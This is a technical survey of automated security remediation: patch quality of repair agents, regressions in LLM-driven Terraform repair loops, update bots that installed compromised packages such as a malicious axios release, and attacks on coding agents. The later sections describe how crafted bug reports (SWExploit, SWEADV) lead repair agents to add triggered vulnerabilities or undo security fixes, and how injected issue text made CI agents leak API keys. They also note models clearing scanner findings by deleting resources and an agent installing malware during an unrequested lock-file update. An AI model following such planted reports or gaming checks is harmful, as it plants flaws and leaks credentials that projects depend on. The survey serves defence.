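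The difference between the two agents in root-cause fixes could be chance, but a direct comparison of their patches is more convincing. On the 144 bugs that both agents had patched successfully, the reviewers preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and rated the rest equal. Kumushi's advantage probably comes from tracing many variants of a crash to find the functions they share before it writes a patch. However, its instructions also included advice on writing good fixes that Codex did not get.

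Shen and colleagues also reviewed patches by hand after automated grading and found that about 7% of the Codex patches PatchBench accepted left part of the root cause unfixed. This figure may be lower than Wang and colleagues' because PatchBench compares outputs, which their grading did not do, but the two studies also used different sets of flaws. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, cites an estimate that about 7% of human-written security patches also do not fully fix their target.

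Of these checks, only review looks directly for the cause, but it is the hardest to scale. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 minutes per patch. At that rate, one reviewer would need almost seven working weeks to review 1,000 patches once, and the study used three reviewers for each patch. Reviewers also make mistakes, particularly in code they don't know.

A team can save some of that time by running the automated checks first and reviewing only the patches that pass. The crash report can help the team decide which of those to review first. A patch that changes only functions listed in the report is worth reviewing early, because it may block the failure where it occurred but leave the error that caused it elsewhere in the code.

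## Repeated repair of cloud configuration files

Many companies describe their cloud systems in infrastructure-as-code files, which a scanner can check before deployment. A remediation agent can keep rewriting a file until the scanner stops reporting problems, but a rewrite that fixes one setting can make another, previously safe setting unsafe. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, found this in 13.8% of their repair sequences by a loose count and 3.3% by a strict one.

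### How the loop works

Terraform is a widely used infrastructure-as-code tool. Each resource, such as a storage bucket or a firewall rule, has its own block in a Terraform file. Checkov, a static analysis tool, checks these blocks against a long list of rules. For example, rule CKV_AWS_356 rejects an access policy that covers "*", meaning every resource, if the policy could have named specific ones.

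A repair loop combines these tools with a language model:

1. The model writes a Terraform file from a description of what the customer needs.
2. A syntax checker and Checkov examine the file.
3. The model receives the list of errors and failed checks and rewrites the file.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until every check passes or the loop reaches its limit.

One repair seldom clears every finding in a configuration file. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) evaluated 96 Terraform repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Each repair targeted a single Checkov finding. The model cleared that finding in 80 cases, but only 10 of the 96 files then passed all of Checkov's rules. Many of the remaining findings probably predated the repairs, since the prompt told the model to leave unrelated resources alone. But some were new. Reviewers judged 23 repairs of deliberately planted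 flaws to be correct, and 10 of those added a new finding, much as Surikov's rewrites of Python programs did. Repeating the repair in a loop seems a natural solution, because the next round can clear the new findings.

Agyekum and Santos tested such a loop on 458 requests from IaC-Eval, a benchmark for Amazon's cloud. They used the models Mistral Large and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with several styles of prompt, and allowed up to five rewrites. They collected 5,968 of what they call timelines, each the series of versions that one request produces under one set of conditions. These contained 4,440 transitions, or pairs of consecutive versions with Checkov results for both. They followed 30 checks based on the guidelines of the non-profit Center for Internet Security.

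### Two ways to count a regression

Agyekum and Santos define a security regression as a check *c* that passes at round *i* and fails at round *i* + 1:

*c* ∈ PASSED(*i*) and *c* ∈ FAILED(*i* + 1)

A file often contains several resources of the same type, so the same check can pass for one and fail for another. The loose count, called "standard" in the paper, applies the definition without accounting for this. The strict count requires that the check passed for every resource it covered at round *i* and failed for every one at round *i* + 1.

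Suppose the online shop keeps product photos in one storage bucket and invoices in another, and a check requires both buckets to be encrypted.

| Before the rewrite | After the rewrite | Loose count | Strict count | Did security get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both encrypted | Neither encrypted | Regression | Regression | Yes |
| Both encrypted | Only photos encrypted | Regression | No regression | Yes |
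| Only photos encrypted | Neither encrypted | Regression | No regression | Yes |
| Only photos encrypted | Only photos encrypted | Regression | No regression | No |

The second row is their own example and shows the weakness of the strict count, which is still zero even though the shop's invoices have lost their encryption. The last row follows from the definition and shows the weakness of the loose count. Nothing has changed, but the check passed for the photos before and fails for the invoices now, so the loose count includes that failure.

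| | Loose count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines with a regression | 823 (13.8%) | 194 (3.3%) |
| Transitions with a regression | 1,103 (24.8%) | 231 (5.2%) |
| Regressions in total | 2,639 | 282 |

Agyekum and Santos treat the difference between the loose and strict counts, about three quarters of the timelines in the loose count, as measurement artefacts. That goes too far, because some of these timelines are cases like the unencrypted invoices, and nobody has counted how many. Agyekum and Santos acknowledge elsewhere that the strict count misses partial losses, and they advise people who run live systems to act on the loose count. The real rate for these 30 checks is probably between the two.

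Both percentages are also lowered by including timelines that could not have shown a regression. The 5,968 timelines contain only 4,440 transitions, so at least 1,528 timelines had no pair of versions to compare. Among the rest, the rates are at least 18.5% and 4.4%.

The choice of count also changes which protections seem most at risk. Access control accounts for 38.5% of loose regressions but only 9.2% of strict ones, while networking rises from 14.2% to 42.6%. Agyekum and Santos conclude that networking and encryption are the more genuine risks. But a file usually contains several access-control resources, so the strict count can rarely register a loss there. A single policy that covers "*" may be enough for an attacker, even if every other policy in the file is narrow. CKV_AWS_356, the rule against such policies, had more loose regressions than any other check.

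### Why rewrites undo safe settings

In 79.0% of the transitions with a loose regression, the model had restructured the file, meaning that it added or removed at least two resource blocks or changed which resource types the file contained. Another 15.5% were small edits that flipped a check, and in 3.6% the model had deleted a security setting. A script assigned these causes, and nobody checked its results by hand. It tested for restructuring first, so a rewrite that both restructured the file and deleted an encryption setting counts only as restructuring.

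Rewrites with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for those without one. In the runs where the records identify the model, Mistral Large typically changed 32 lines at a time and had a loose regression in 38% of its timelines, while Gemini typically changed 8 lines and had one in 3%. A model that rewrites a whole block has to reproduce every safe setting in it, and the usual feedback doesn't help because it lists only the checks that failed, not the ones the previous version passed.

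These figures come from models that Agyekum and Santos chose in December 2024, and newer models may make smaller edits. The researchers ran each configuration only once. The models wrote every file from scratch for a benchmark, and nobody deployed the files, so the results show failed checks rather than data that an attacker could reach.

In some runs, the prompt included relevant passages from security guidelines and Terraform documentation. All 194 strict regressions occurred in the 3,742 timelines without these passages, and none in the 2,226 with them. The passages may have helped, but Agyekum and Santos also warn that some timelines may combine versions from separate runs, in which case an apparent regression could just be a difference between two unrelated files.

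### What the best score hides

Earlier studies of these loops reported the best score so far, which can never fall, even when a rewrite damages the file. If a file passes 24 of the 30 checks, then 27, then 25, the reported scores are 24, 27 and 27. Agyekum and Santos instead reported the actual score at each round.

| Rewrites so far | Timelines with results | Average share of checks passed | Timelines with a loose regression so far |
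|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,649 | 73.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 3,151 | 74.7% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 17.8% |
| 3 | 1,878 | 83.1% | 20.8% |
| 4 | 1,393 | 83.4% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 1,029 | 82.6% | 23.3% |

The average score falls from 83.4% to 82.6% at the fifth rewrite, a drop that reporting only the best score so far would hide. But this is weak evidence that the rewrite did damage, because the two averages cover different sets of files. Files that pass every check leave the loop, and those that remain tend to be the difficult ones.

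The regression counts are better evidence. About 21% of the fifth rewrites contained a loose regression, although the average score fell by less than a point. Even the actual score does not show most of these regressions, because a file that gains a logging check and loses a firewall check scores the same as before.

Of the loose regressions, 36.6% disappeared later in the same timeline, usually at the next rewrite. That is a reason not to abandon a loop at the first regression, but nearly two thirds persisted. Some checks also kept flipping between pass and fail, so a fix did not always last.

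Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third rewrite, because the fourth adds only 0.3 percentage points. A limit is sensible, but the argument for exactly three is weak because it depends on the same shifting averages and on a cut-off of half a percentage point, which they admit is subjective. The third rewrite also had the highest rate of loose regressions, at 29.5%. The exact limit matters less if the tool saves every version, since it can then return an earlier one when the last is worse.

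### Similar experiments on ordinary code

Agyekum and Santos describe their work as an extension of *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025). That experiment started with ten short C and Java programs that reviewers had found free of vulnerabilities. GPT-4o rewrote each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, which asked for more speed, new features, better security or just better code.

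Shukla and colleagues report 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but they don't show how they calculated this. The baseline can't be the original programs, which had no known vulnerabilities, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Agyekum and Santos compare the figure with their own 13.8% and call the Terraform rate lower, but the two aren't comparable because 37.6% is the growth in a number of vulnerabilities and 13.8% is a share of timelines.

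The security prompts are more relevant to repair. They produced 38 of the 387 vulnerabilities, while the feature prompts produced 158, so asking for security did help. But only 27% of the security rounds made a program safer overall, and most of those were among the first three rounds. The model also added unnecessary layers of encryption and replaced standard library functions with its own faulty versions. No scanner guided these rewrites, so the experiment can't show what a scanner would have changed.

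In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested a scanner. They had models rewrite 24 small Python and Java programs for ten rounds. With GPT-4o and no safeguards, 43.7% of the rewrite series ended with more scanner findings than they began with. The team then used GPT-5-Nano to compare several gates, which are automatic tests that reject bad rewrites.

Chen and colleagues mainly measured latent degradation, the loss of protective code that a scanner doesn't report. For example, when a user asked for simpler code, a model deleted a function that validated input. The database queries were still safe from SQL injection, so the scanner reported nothing, but the program had lost a layer of defence. To detect such losses, they had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, review the first and last versions of each program.

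| Gate after each rewrite | Series with more serious scanner findings | Series with latent degradation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Scanner | 0% | 20.8% |
| Program's tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Tests and scanner | 0% | 12.5% |
| Chen and colleagues' full system | 0% | 2.1% |

Latent degradation rose from 12.5% to 20.8% with the scanner as the gate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger rewrites. Their data don't support this, because the total amount of code changed was slightly lower with the scanner than without it. The percentages fit 12 and 20 series out of 96 per gate, so the rise could also be chance. Adding the tests to the scanner brought the rate back to 12.5%, which is hard to explain if the scanner itself caused the rise.

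In the experiment, the scanner result was perfect with the gate in place, but about a fifth of the series had lost some of their defences. A team that looked only at the scanner would have concluded that the gate had solved the problem.

### How unscanned protections get worse

A scanner-driven loop can weaken protections the scanner doesn't check, even if the model never tries to cheat. Each rewrite changes settings unrelated to the finding. If a change breaks a setting the scanner checks, the next scan reports it and the model can repair it, but damage to other settings usually stays because nothing in the loop prompts a repair. More rounds create more opportunities for such damage, even as the score keeps improving.

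In the shop's Terraform file, for example, a firewall rule might let only the web server connect to the database. Checkov's rule CKV_AWS_277 rejects firewall rules that open every port to the whole internet. If a rewrite opened just the database port to the whole internet, the file would still pass that check. The loop would catch the change only if another check rejected it.

The model can also clear a finding by deleting the resource that caused it. Checkov's rule CKV_AWS_338 requires certain logs to be kept for at least a year. If the model removes the log, the failure disappears because the check has nothing to examine, but investigators would lose records they need after an attack. Neither the loose nor the strict count would include this deletion, since both require a check to fail after the rewrite.

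Alsaid and colleagues report a more direct form of evasion, but the evidence is doubtful. They judged 10 of 14 repairs to real-world files "deceptive", meaning that the finding disappeared but the weakness remained. Nine of the ten involved CKV2_AWS_11, which they describe as a rule against access policies covering "*". But Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* describes a rule with a matching number, APPSEC2_AWS_11, as a check that network traffic logs are switched on. If these are the same rule, the researchers misread most of their cases. They also found no deceptive repairs among 31 from the same collection after supplying dependencies the files needed.

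### Protecting settings that already work

Chen and colleagues' full system had the lowest rate of latent degradation, at 2.1% of the series. Before each rewrite, it lists the code that protects the program, such as functions that validate input or check permissions. It then rejects a rewrite that removes any of the most important items, fails the tests, adds serious scanner findings or changes too many lines. The system completed just 77% of the requested changes because it rejected the rest. Agyekum and Santos propose a similar loop for Terraform that would lock settings that already pass, but they have not tested it.

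A team can check its own loop by recording the result of every check for each resource separately, before the first rewrite and after the last, and comparing the two records. The comparison would show that the invoice bucket passed the encryption check at first and now fails it, regardless of the results for the photos. It should also list resources that have disappeared. Because models often rename or split resources, someone may have to match the old and new blocks by hand.

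That comparison covers only what Checkov examines. To test the rest, the team can add a few safe settings that no Checkov rule covers, such as a database port open to only one address, and run the loop on unrelated findings. If any of those settings is weaker by the end, the loop fails the test, even if the file passes every Checkov check.

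## Automatic dependency upgrades that install a compromised release

When a flaw is in a third-party package, the usual fix is to install a newer version. Update bots have automated this for years, but they can install malware if an attacker takes over the package. In March 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of axios, a JavaScript package with more than 100 million downloads a week. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* found that a bot had added the malicious version to a public project within five minutes.

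### From an alert to a version change

Most projects list the packages they depend on and the range of versions they accept. A lock file then records the exact versions in use, so that every machine installs the same ones. GitHub's Dependabot and its competitor Renovate edit these files for two different reasons:

- A security update responds to an advisory, a public notice that certain versions of a package contain a flaw. The bot proposes a version without the flaw.
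- A version update just keeps the project current. The bot finds a newer release and proposes it, whether or not the old one has a known flaw.

In both cases the bot opens a pull request and the project's automated tests run. Many projects then use a rule to merge the request automatically. A typical rule merges every Dependabot request that passes the tests, unless the first part of the version number changes, which means the release may break existing programs. With a simple search, GitGuardian found thousands of projects with auto-merge rules for Dependabot.

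Only a security update is remediation in the strict sense, but a rule like this one treats both kinds alike.

Newer agents handle more of the upgrade process. Help Net Security's *Legit Security extends automated fixes to vulnerable open-source dependencies* describes one that looks for the smallest version change that removes the flaw, updates the lock file, scans the package before and after, and opens a pull request. If the fix requires a major new version, a language model also proposes changes to the project's own code. According to the vendor, the pull request marks those changes as not independently verified.

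### Three hours of a malicious axios

*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the axios lead maintainer's description of how the attack began. Someone posing as a company founder invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The "update" he installed gave the attacker control of his computer and of his account on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

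The malicious axios releases added a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, which ran the attacker's code as soon as it was installed. The table uses the maintainer's times, GitGuardian's measurements of bot activity, and Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* for the first detection and the advisory.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | The attacker publishes a harmless version of plain-crypto-js |
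| 30 March, 23:59 | The attacker publishes a malicious version of it |
| 31 March, 00:05 | A scanner run by the security company Socket flags that version |
| 00:21 | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1 |
| About 00:25 | Dependabot upgrades the first public project to it |
| About 01:00 | A second malicious version, axios 0.30.4, appears; users report the compromise and the attacker deletes their reports |
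| About 01:16 | The code generator JHipster merges the upgrade automatically |
| 01:38 | Another axios developer raises the alarm and contacts npm |
| 01:50 | The security company Elastic files an advisory with the axios project |
| 03:15 | npm removes both malicious versions |

GitGuardian counted at least 895 public repositories that upgraded to a malicious version, and could still examine 527 of them. In 313 of those, the upgrade went directly to a branch, and in the other 214 it came through a pull request. Bots opened 154 of the pull requests, including 111 from Dependabot and 30 from Renovate. Of the bots' pull requests, 95 were merged into the projects' main code, 50 of them by a bot.

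People apparently merged the other 45, so human approval gave little protection. A pull request for a version update may show little more than a changed number and some lock file entries, and a reviewer who reads only that has no reason to object. JHipster's pull request was merged after 16 minutes. The project's tests evidently passed, probably because the malicious axios still did everything the real one did.

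OpenAI also ran the malicious version, in the automated process that signs its Mac applications and had access to the certificate that proves they come from OpenAI. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate, but the company replaced the certificate anyway and required Mac users to update their OpenAI applications. It blamed two settings: the process referred to a third-party component by a label that could change, and it had no minimum age for new packages.

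### Why a second scan finds nothing

An ordinary vulnerability scanner compares the versions a project uses with published advisories. JHipster merged the upgrade half an hour before Elastic filed its advisory, so a scan at that moment would have found no known flaw in axios 1.14.1. If the previous version had a known flaw, scans before and after the upgrade would have shown an improvement.

The same applies to an agent that rescans before it opens a pull request. A scan showing that the old flaw is gone can't establish that an hour-old release is safe.

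A scanner that examines what a package does has a better chance of catching a compromised release. Socket flagged plain-crypto-js 16 minutes before the attacker published the first malicious axios release. However, that warning protects only projects whose update process checks for it, and npm did not remove the axios releases for another three hours.

### Labels that move and pins that follow them

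An earlier attack spread without a new version number. Projects on GitHub often build and test their code with reusable components called actions. They usually refer to an action by a tag, a label such as "v4" that the action's owner can move to different code. On 14 March 2025, at 16:57 UTC, an attacker compromised tj-actions/changed-files, an action used by more than 23,000 repositories. According to *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025), the attacker moved all 361 tags to malicious code that could leak passwords and keys from the build machine's memory. Any project that used a tag ran this code at its next build, even without an update bot. CISA (2025) told users to check everything up to noon on 15 March, about 19 hours after the attack began.

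Accounts of how the code got in differ. Unit 42 reports that the attacker disguised it as Renovate's work and added it to a genuine Renovate pull request, which then merged automatically. In the discussion *Tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromised*, Renovate's maintainer agreed about the disguise but believed the code was never part of any branch. He was writing partly from memory because GitHub had taken the repository down. If Unit 42 is right, automatic merging helped the attacker compromise the action as well as spread the compromised version.

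The standard defence is to pin an action, which means referring to its exact code by a hash, a fingerprint that changes if the code does. But an update bot may replace the hash when the version tag is moved to different code. Renovate's maintainer said that the bot proposed the compromised tj-actions code to other projects, some of which merged it automatically. GitGuardian saw the same problem in 2026, after attackers compromised trivy-action, which runs a security scanner. In a few projects, Renovate replaced the safe hash with the hash of the malicious code, even though the version number had not changed.

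Opening the pull request was often enough to run the malicious code, even if a reviewer later rejected the upgrade, because the tests started immediately and used the new version of the action. With GitHub's ordinary trigger for pull requests, the code could read the repository but not its stored secrets. A more powerful trigger, `pull_request_target`, gave it access to the secrets as well.

GitGuardian recommends configuring Renovate not to change a hash unless the version also changes, but its sample rule seems to block the wrong operation. The rule names `pinDigest`, which adds a hash where there was none, according to Renovate's *Minimum Release Age*. Renovate calls the replacement of an existing hash `digest`, so the rule would need to block that instead.

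A compromised security tool can also spread malware to the products it checks. SANS Internet Storm Center's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) reports that on 22 April 2026 attackers replaced the official copies of KICS, a scanner for infrastructure-as-code files. By this account, Dependabot brought the malicious scanner into the build system of Bitwarden, a password manager, and a malicious version of Bitwarden's command-line tool appeared on npm that evening. That version was downloaded about 334 times before its removal. SANS relies on other companies' analyses for Dependabot's role, so that step is less certain than the rest.

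### Waiting a few days

The simplest remedy is a minimum release age, or cooldown, which makes the bot ignore a release until it has been public for a set time. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing a version update, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). PyPI (2026), the main registry for Python packages, also recommends a cooldown and uses three days as an example.

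The argument for waiting is that registries usually remove malicious releases quickly. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and says a cooldown could have stopped most of the short-lived ones. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) calculates that even a 12-hour cooldown would have blocked the axios and s1ngularity attacks. StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* reports that a second compromise of LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting to AI models, lasted less than two hours in October 2026.

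| Malicious release | Date | Time available | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug | September 2025 | About 2 hours | GitHub |
| s1ngularity packages | 2025 | About 4 hours | Datadog Security Labs |
| axios 1.14.1 | 31 March 2026 | 2 hours 54 minutes | Solar Designer |
| KICS scanner images | 22 April 2026 | 1 hour 24 minutes | SANS Internet Storm Center |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October 2026 | At most 1 hour 39 minutes | StepSecurity |

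These cases make the remedy look better than it is, because all of the attacks were noticed quickly. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would not have prevented the other two. Neither his count nor GitHub's review shows how many attacks last between three and seven days, which a team would need to know to choose between a three-day and a seven-day wait.

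The axios case suggests that some malicious releases would still be discovered even if everybody waited to install them, because Socket's scanner flagged the planted package without waiting for victims. However, Datadog expects some attackers to delay their malware until the waiting period has passed, and code that does nothing on installation takes longer to find.

### The cost to genuine fixes

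Waiting also delays repairs, and a three-day delay matters if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Dependabot and Renovate both exempt security updates from the delay and propose them immediately. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* warns that the exemption only helps if the project has switched security updates on. Otherwise, urgent fixes are delayed too.

Package managers, the programs that install packages, can also enforce a waiting period, but developers may have to add exemptions by hand. codenote's *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* describes an urgent fix for React, a popular web library, that a one-day wait would have blocked. The developer exempted React and its related packages by name. Unless someone removes that exemption, it will also let through a later malicious release of React. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* (2026)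 shows a safer exception for a recently installed package, which is tied to a date so that later releases still have to wait.

The delay adds less risk than it may seem to, because most of the flaws that attackers exploit daily are years old, as Verizon found, and their fixes are long past any three-day wait. An agent that chooses the smallest sufficient upgrade will often choose one of these older releases. When a fix is new, the team has to weigh the known flaw against the small chance that the release is malicious. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, skipping the wait is usually better, but someone should first confirm with the maintainers that the release is theirs.

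An attacker who took over a package with a known flaw could exploit the exemption by presenting a malicious release as the fix. If the advisory then named that release, the bots would propose it without waiting. The axios attacker did not try this but still reached hundreds of projects through a version update.

### Where the waiting period fails

A waiting period works only if every program that installs packages applies it. Renovate does not manage indirect dependencies, the packages that a project's own packages rely on, so its documentation advises setting a minimum age in the package manager too. Renovate passes the age limit to npm when it updates the lock file. If the update fails because the project already contains a package newer than the limit allows, Renovate tries again without the limit and logs a warning.

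Malicious code can also pass the age check immediately if an old tag is moved to point to it, because Renovate may judge an action's age by the original release date. In versions before 44.3.1, Renovate also opened pull requests for new hashes before the waiting period had ended, according to VulnCheck's *Renovate before 44.3.1 authentication bypass via digest updates*.

Introducing the setting across a company also takes time. After the axios incident, OpenAI began adding minimum package ages to its employees' computers in stages. In May, malware in TanStack, another set of JavaScript packages, reached two computers that did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the attacker stole a limited set of credentials from the company's code repositories. Mac users had to update their OpenAI applications a second time.

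Coding agents make consistent settings harder to maintain because they may use a package manager the team has not configured. In March 2026, a coding agent decided to update the lock file of a machine-learning experiment and installed a malicious version of LiteLLM. Monitoring did not cover the experiment, and someone noticed the problem only because the computer was unusually busy. GitGuardian, which helped investigate the case, advises setting a minimum release age in every available package manager, including those nobody uses.

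### Packages that a model invents

An update bot only changes the version of a package that the project already uses, but a coding agent can add new packages. Language models sometimes propose packages that do not exist. Installation fails if nobody has registered the name, but anyone can register an unused name on npm or PyPI. An attacker can therefore ask a popular model ordinary programming questions, note which invented names recur, and publish malware under them. The next agent that proposes one of these names will install the attacker's package.

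An invented version number for a real package is less dangerous, because only someone with access to the maintainers' account can publish that version.

Scanning for known vulnerabilities won't detect a newly registered malicious package, for the same reason it missed the compromised axios release. A waiting period is also weaker here, because the attacker can register the name months in advance. It is safer to let the agent upgrade packages already in the lock file but require a person to approve any new name. That person can check who publishes the package, how long it has existed and whether established projects use it.

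### Publishing a harmless release as a test

A team can test its upgrade process with a package it controls. It adds the package to a test project that has the same bots, merge rules and package managers as its real projects. The team then publishes a new version that records where it was installed and which secrets it could have read, without copying the secrets. The process fails if, before the waiting period ends, a bot proposes the version, a test runs it or a rule merges it.

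The package must not fall under an exemption for internal software, or the test will fail for the wrong reason. To find gaps that a simple version update would miss, the team should then repeat the test with the new version as an indirect dependency, with an action whose tag the team has moved, and with a coding agent that can choose its own package manager.

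## Bug reports that steer a repair agent to an insecure patch

An attacker who wants a coding agent to write insecure code may only have to file a bug report, whereas the attacker behind the malicious axios release first had to take over a maintainer's account. *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He et al., 2025) tested this with SWExploit, a program that rewrites genuine bug reports so that an agent repairs the bug and adds a vulnerability in the same patch. Depending on the agent and model, 71% to 91% of the patches that repaired the bug also contained the vulnerability.

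### Why an agent has to trust the report

A bug report, which GitHub calls an issue, usually describes the problem, the steps that reproduce it and the behaviour the reporter expected. An agent can run the steps to see what the program does, but it often can't confirm that this behaviour is wrong, because the report may be its only source on what the program should do.

Suppose a developer limited the length of searches in the online shop to stop attackers from overloading the database. A stranger correctly reports that the limit blocks searches for long product names and asks for its removal. The agent reproduces the problem and removes the limit.

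The usual advice against indirect prompt injection, where planted text acts as instructions, is to tell the model to treat outside text only as data. This advice suits an agent that sorts bug reports into categories, but a repair agent's job is to do what the report requests.

In a public project, almost anyone can file a bug report. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) write that requiring a login doesn't help much, because attackers can create or buy fake accounts. They add that malicious reports face less scrutiny than malicious code contributions and are easier to mass-produce.

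### How SWExploit plants a flaw

SWExploit assumes that the project merges patches automatically once the tests pass, or that its reviewer is careless. The attacker can file reports and see the agent's patches but can't change the code, the tests or the agent. The attack has three stages:

1. Find a place for the flaw. SWExploit traces which functions run when the real bug occurs and picks one that handles text.
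2. Rewrite the report. A language model keeps the description of the real bug and adds false technical details that make the vulnerable code look like part of the repair.
3. Refine the report. SWExploit checks whether the agent's patch contains the vulnerable code and whether the rest of the program calls it. It then revises the report, up to ten times.

The planted code runs only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose, so the program handles all other input normally.

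Chen and colleagues used 300 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. They tested three agents (SWE-agent, the simpler mini-SWE-agent, and ExpeRepair) in 12 combinations with five Claude and Gemini models. In the main experiment, the planted flaw let an attacker run commands on the computer. Three earlier attack methods, adapted for comparison, planted a flaw in at most 20% of the correct patches.

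The 91% rate came from mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11% of the bugs, so it represents about 30 patches from 300 reports. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 87% but fixed 45% of the bugs, so about 39% of all the reports led it to write a correct repair with a planted flaw. The stronger model was more useful to the attacker because more of its patches passed the tests.

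The researchers also tried to trigger the planted flaws with a small set of inputs and succeeded on 10% to 73% of the correct patches. The true share is probably higher, since a few inputs can't cover every way an agent might write the code.

### Results on newer models

In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran SWExploit's reports on three newer models: GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R. They also built SWEADV, a set of 750 malicious reports based on 150 bugs, with five types of planted flaw for each bug. The table gives the success rate in two ways because the studies measured it differently. The first figure for the original study and the second figures in the last two rows were calculated from the published rates.

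| Test | Share of all reports that succeeded | Share of test-passing patches with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| SWExploit, original study | 8–39% | 71–91% |
| SWExploit, rerun on newer models | 19–26% | 20–28% |
| SWEADV | 49–54% | 74–83% |

The rerun suggests progress, but it used one fixed text for all three models, whereas SWExploit normally adapts its text to the agent under attack. Trad and colleagues also had to reconstruct the reports for four of the five types of flaw. However, the original study found that text written for one model often worked about as well on another, so the newer models may really be harder to fool with these reports.

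SWEADV's reports also had an advantage, because the researchers kept only those that had already fooled a test agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers can screen their reports the same way on their own computers, so the higher rates are the better guide to how often a prepared attack would succeed.

In one example, the agent fixed the reported bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, but also added a helper that runs any command it finds in a certain environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program. The patch passed the tests. However, all of SWEADV's planted flaws take their input from environment variables, which an outsider usually can't set on someone else's computer, so many of the flaws would help an attacker who already had some access more than a stranger on the internet.

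The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the 206 reports that had fooled all three models, and 85.4% of them fooled it too. They suggest that better coding models might be easier to fool because they follow instructions so well. The test can't establish this, because it left out every report that had failed on at least one of the other models. The result does imply that at least 23% of the full set would fool Opus 4.5.

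### Asking an agent to undo a security fix

An attacker can also reopen an old vulnerability by filing a bug report that complains about its fix. Przymus and colleagues wrote 51 malicious reports for private copies of five Python projects and gave them to SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 46 cases. In 13 of these, the attacker only wanted to waste the project's time. The other 33 successes came from 38 attempts to weaken security.

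Fourteen of the reports asked the agent to undo a security fix, and it reopened the vulnerability in 13 cases. In one of those cases, it removed a Django check that rejected certain suspicious HTML tags. Neither GitHub's Copilot review nor CodeQL flagged the change.

Seven of the 14 reversals clearly failed existing tests, perhaps because the developers had added a test with the original fix. Of all 38 security attacks, 24 caused no new test failures.

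The SWExploit study adapted this method for comparison, and it succeeded in at most 7% of correct patches. The study counted a success only if the patch fixed an existing bug and the program called the planted code, while Przymus and colleagues counted any patch that achieved the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants the agent to remove an old fix doesn't need a real bug.

### Why passing the tests gives no protection

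A project's tests run the inputs its developers thought of. In an open-source project, the attacker can read those tests and choose a trigger that none of them uses. Stricter test oracles have the same problem. Variants of the original proof of concept test the reported bug rather than the planted one, and comparing the old and new versions on ordinary inputs shows no difference because those inputs never reach the planted code.

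When an agent introduces a flaw by accident, an attacker still has to find it, and it may be harmless. An attacker who plants a flaw has chosen the weakness, knows the input that triggers it, and can check the public patch to see whether the agent included it. If the agent didn't, the attacker can file another report, so a success rate of 8% per report is not very reassuring.

### Agents that hold credentials in the build pipeline

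An attacker can also try to steal the secrets an agent can reach. Many projects run agents in their build pipeline, the automated process that tests and releases code. Anthropic's security-review action, for example, starts automatically when someone opens a pull request. The agent reads text that a stranger may have written, on a machine that may hold passwords and keys.

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on such agents. In his account, reproduced by ThreatCluster, text in an issue led Google's Gemini CLI Action to publish its own API key, the password it uses to access the model. Guan also got past three protections on GitHub's Copilot agent, including a network firewall. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that the third target was Anthropic's security-review action. All three vendors paid Guan, but none had published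 an advisory by 15 April. Some users were pinned to a vulnerable version, Guan told Lyons, and pinning blocks fixes as well as malicious updates.

Microsoft (2026) found a similar flaw in another Anthropic product, Claude Code Action. The product could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands the agent ran, but the agent's file-reading tool lacked this protection and could open a system file containing the same secrets. In a laboratory test, planted text led the agent to reveal an API key in a form that GitHub's secret scanner did not recognise. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in Claude Code 2.1.128 on 5 May.

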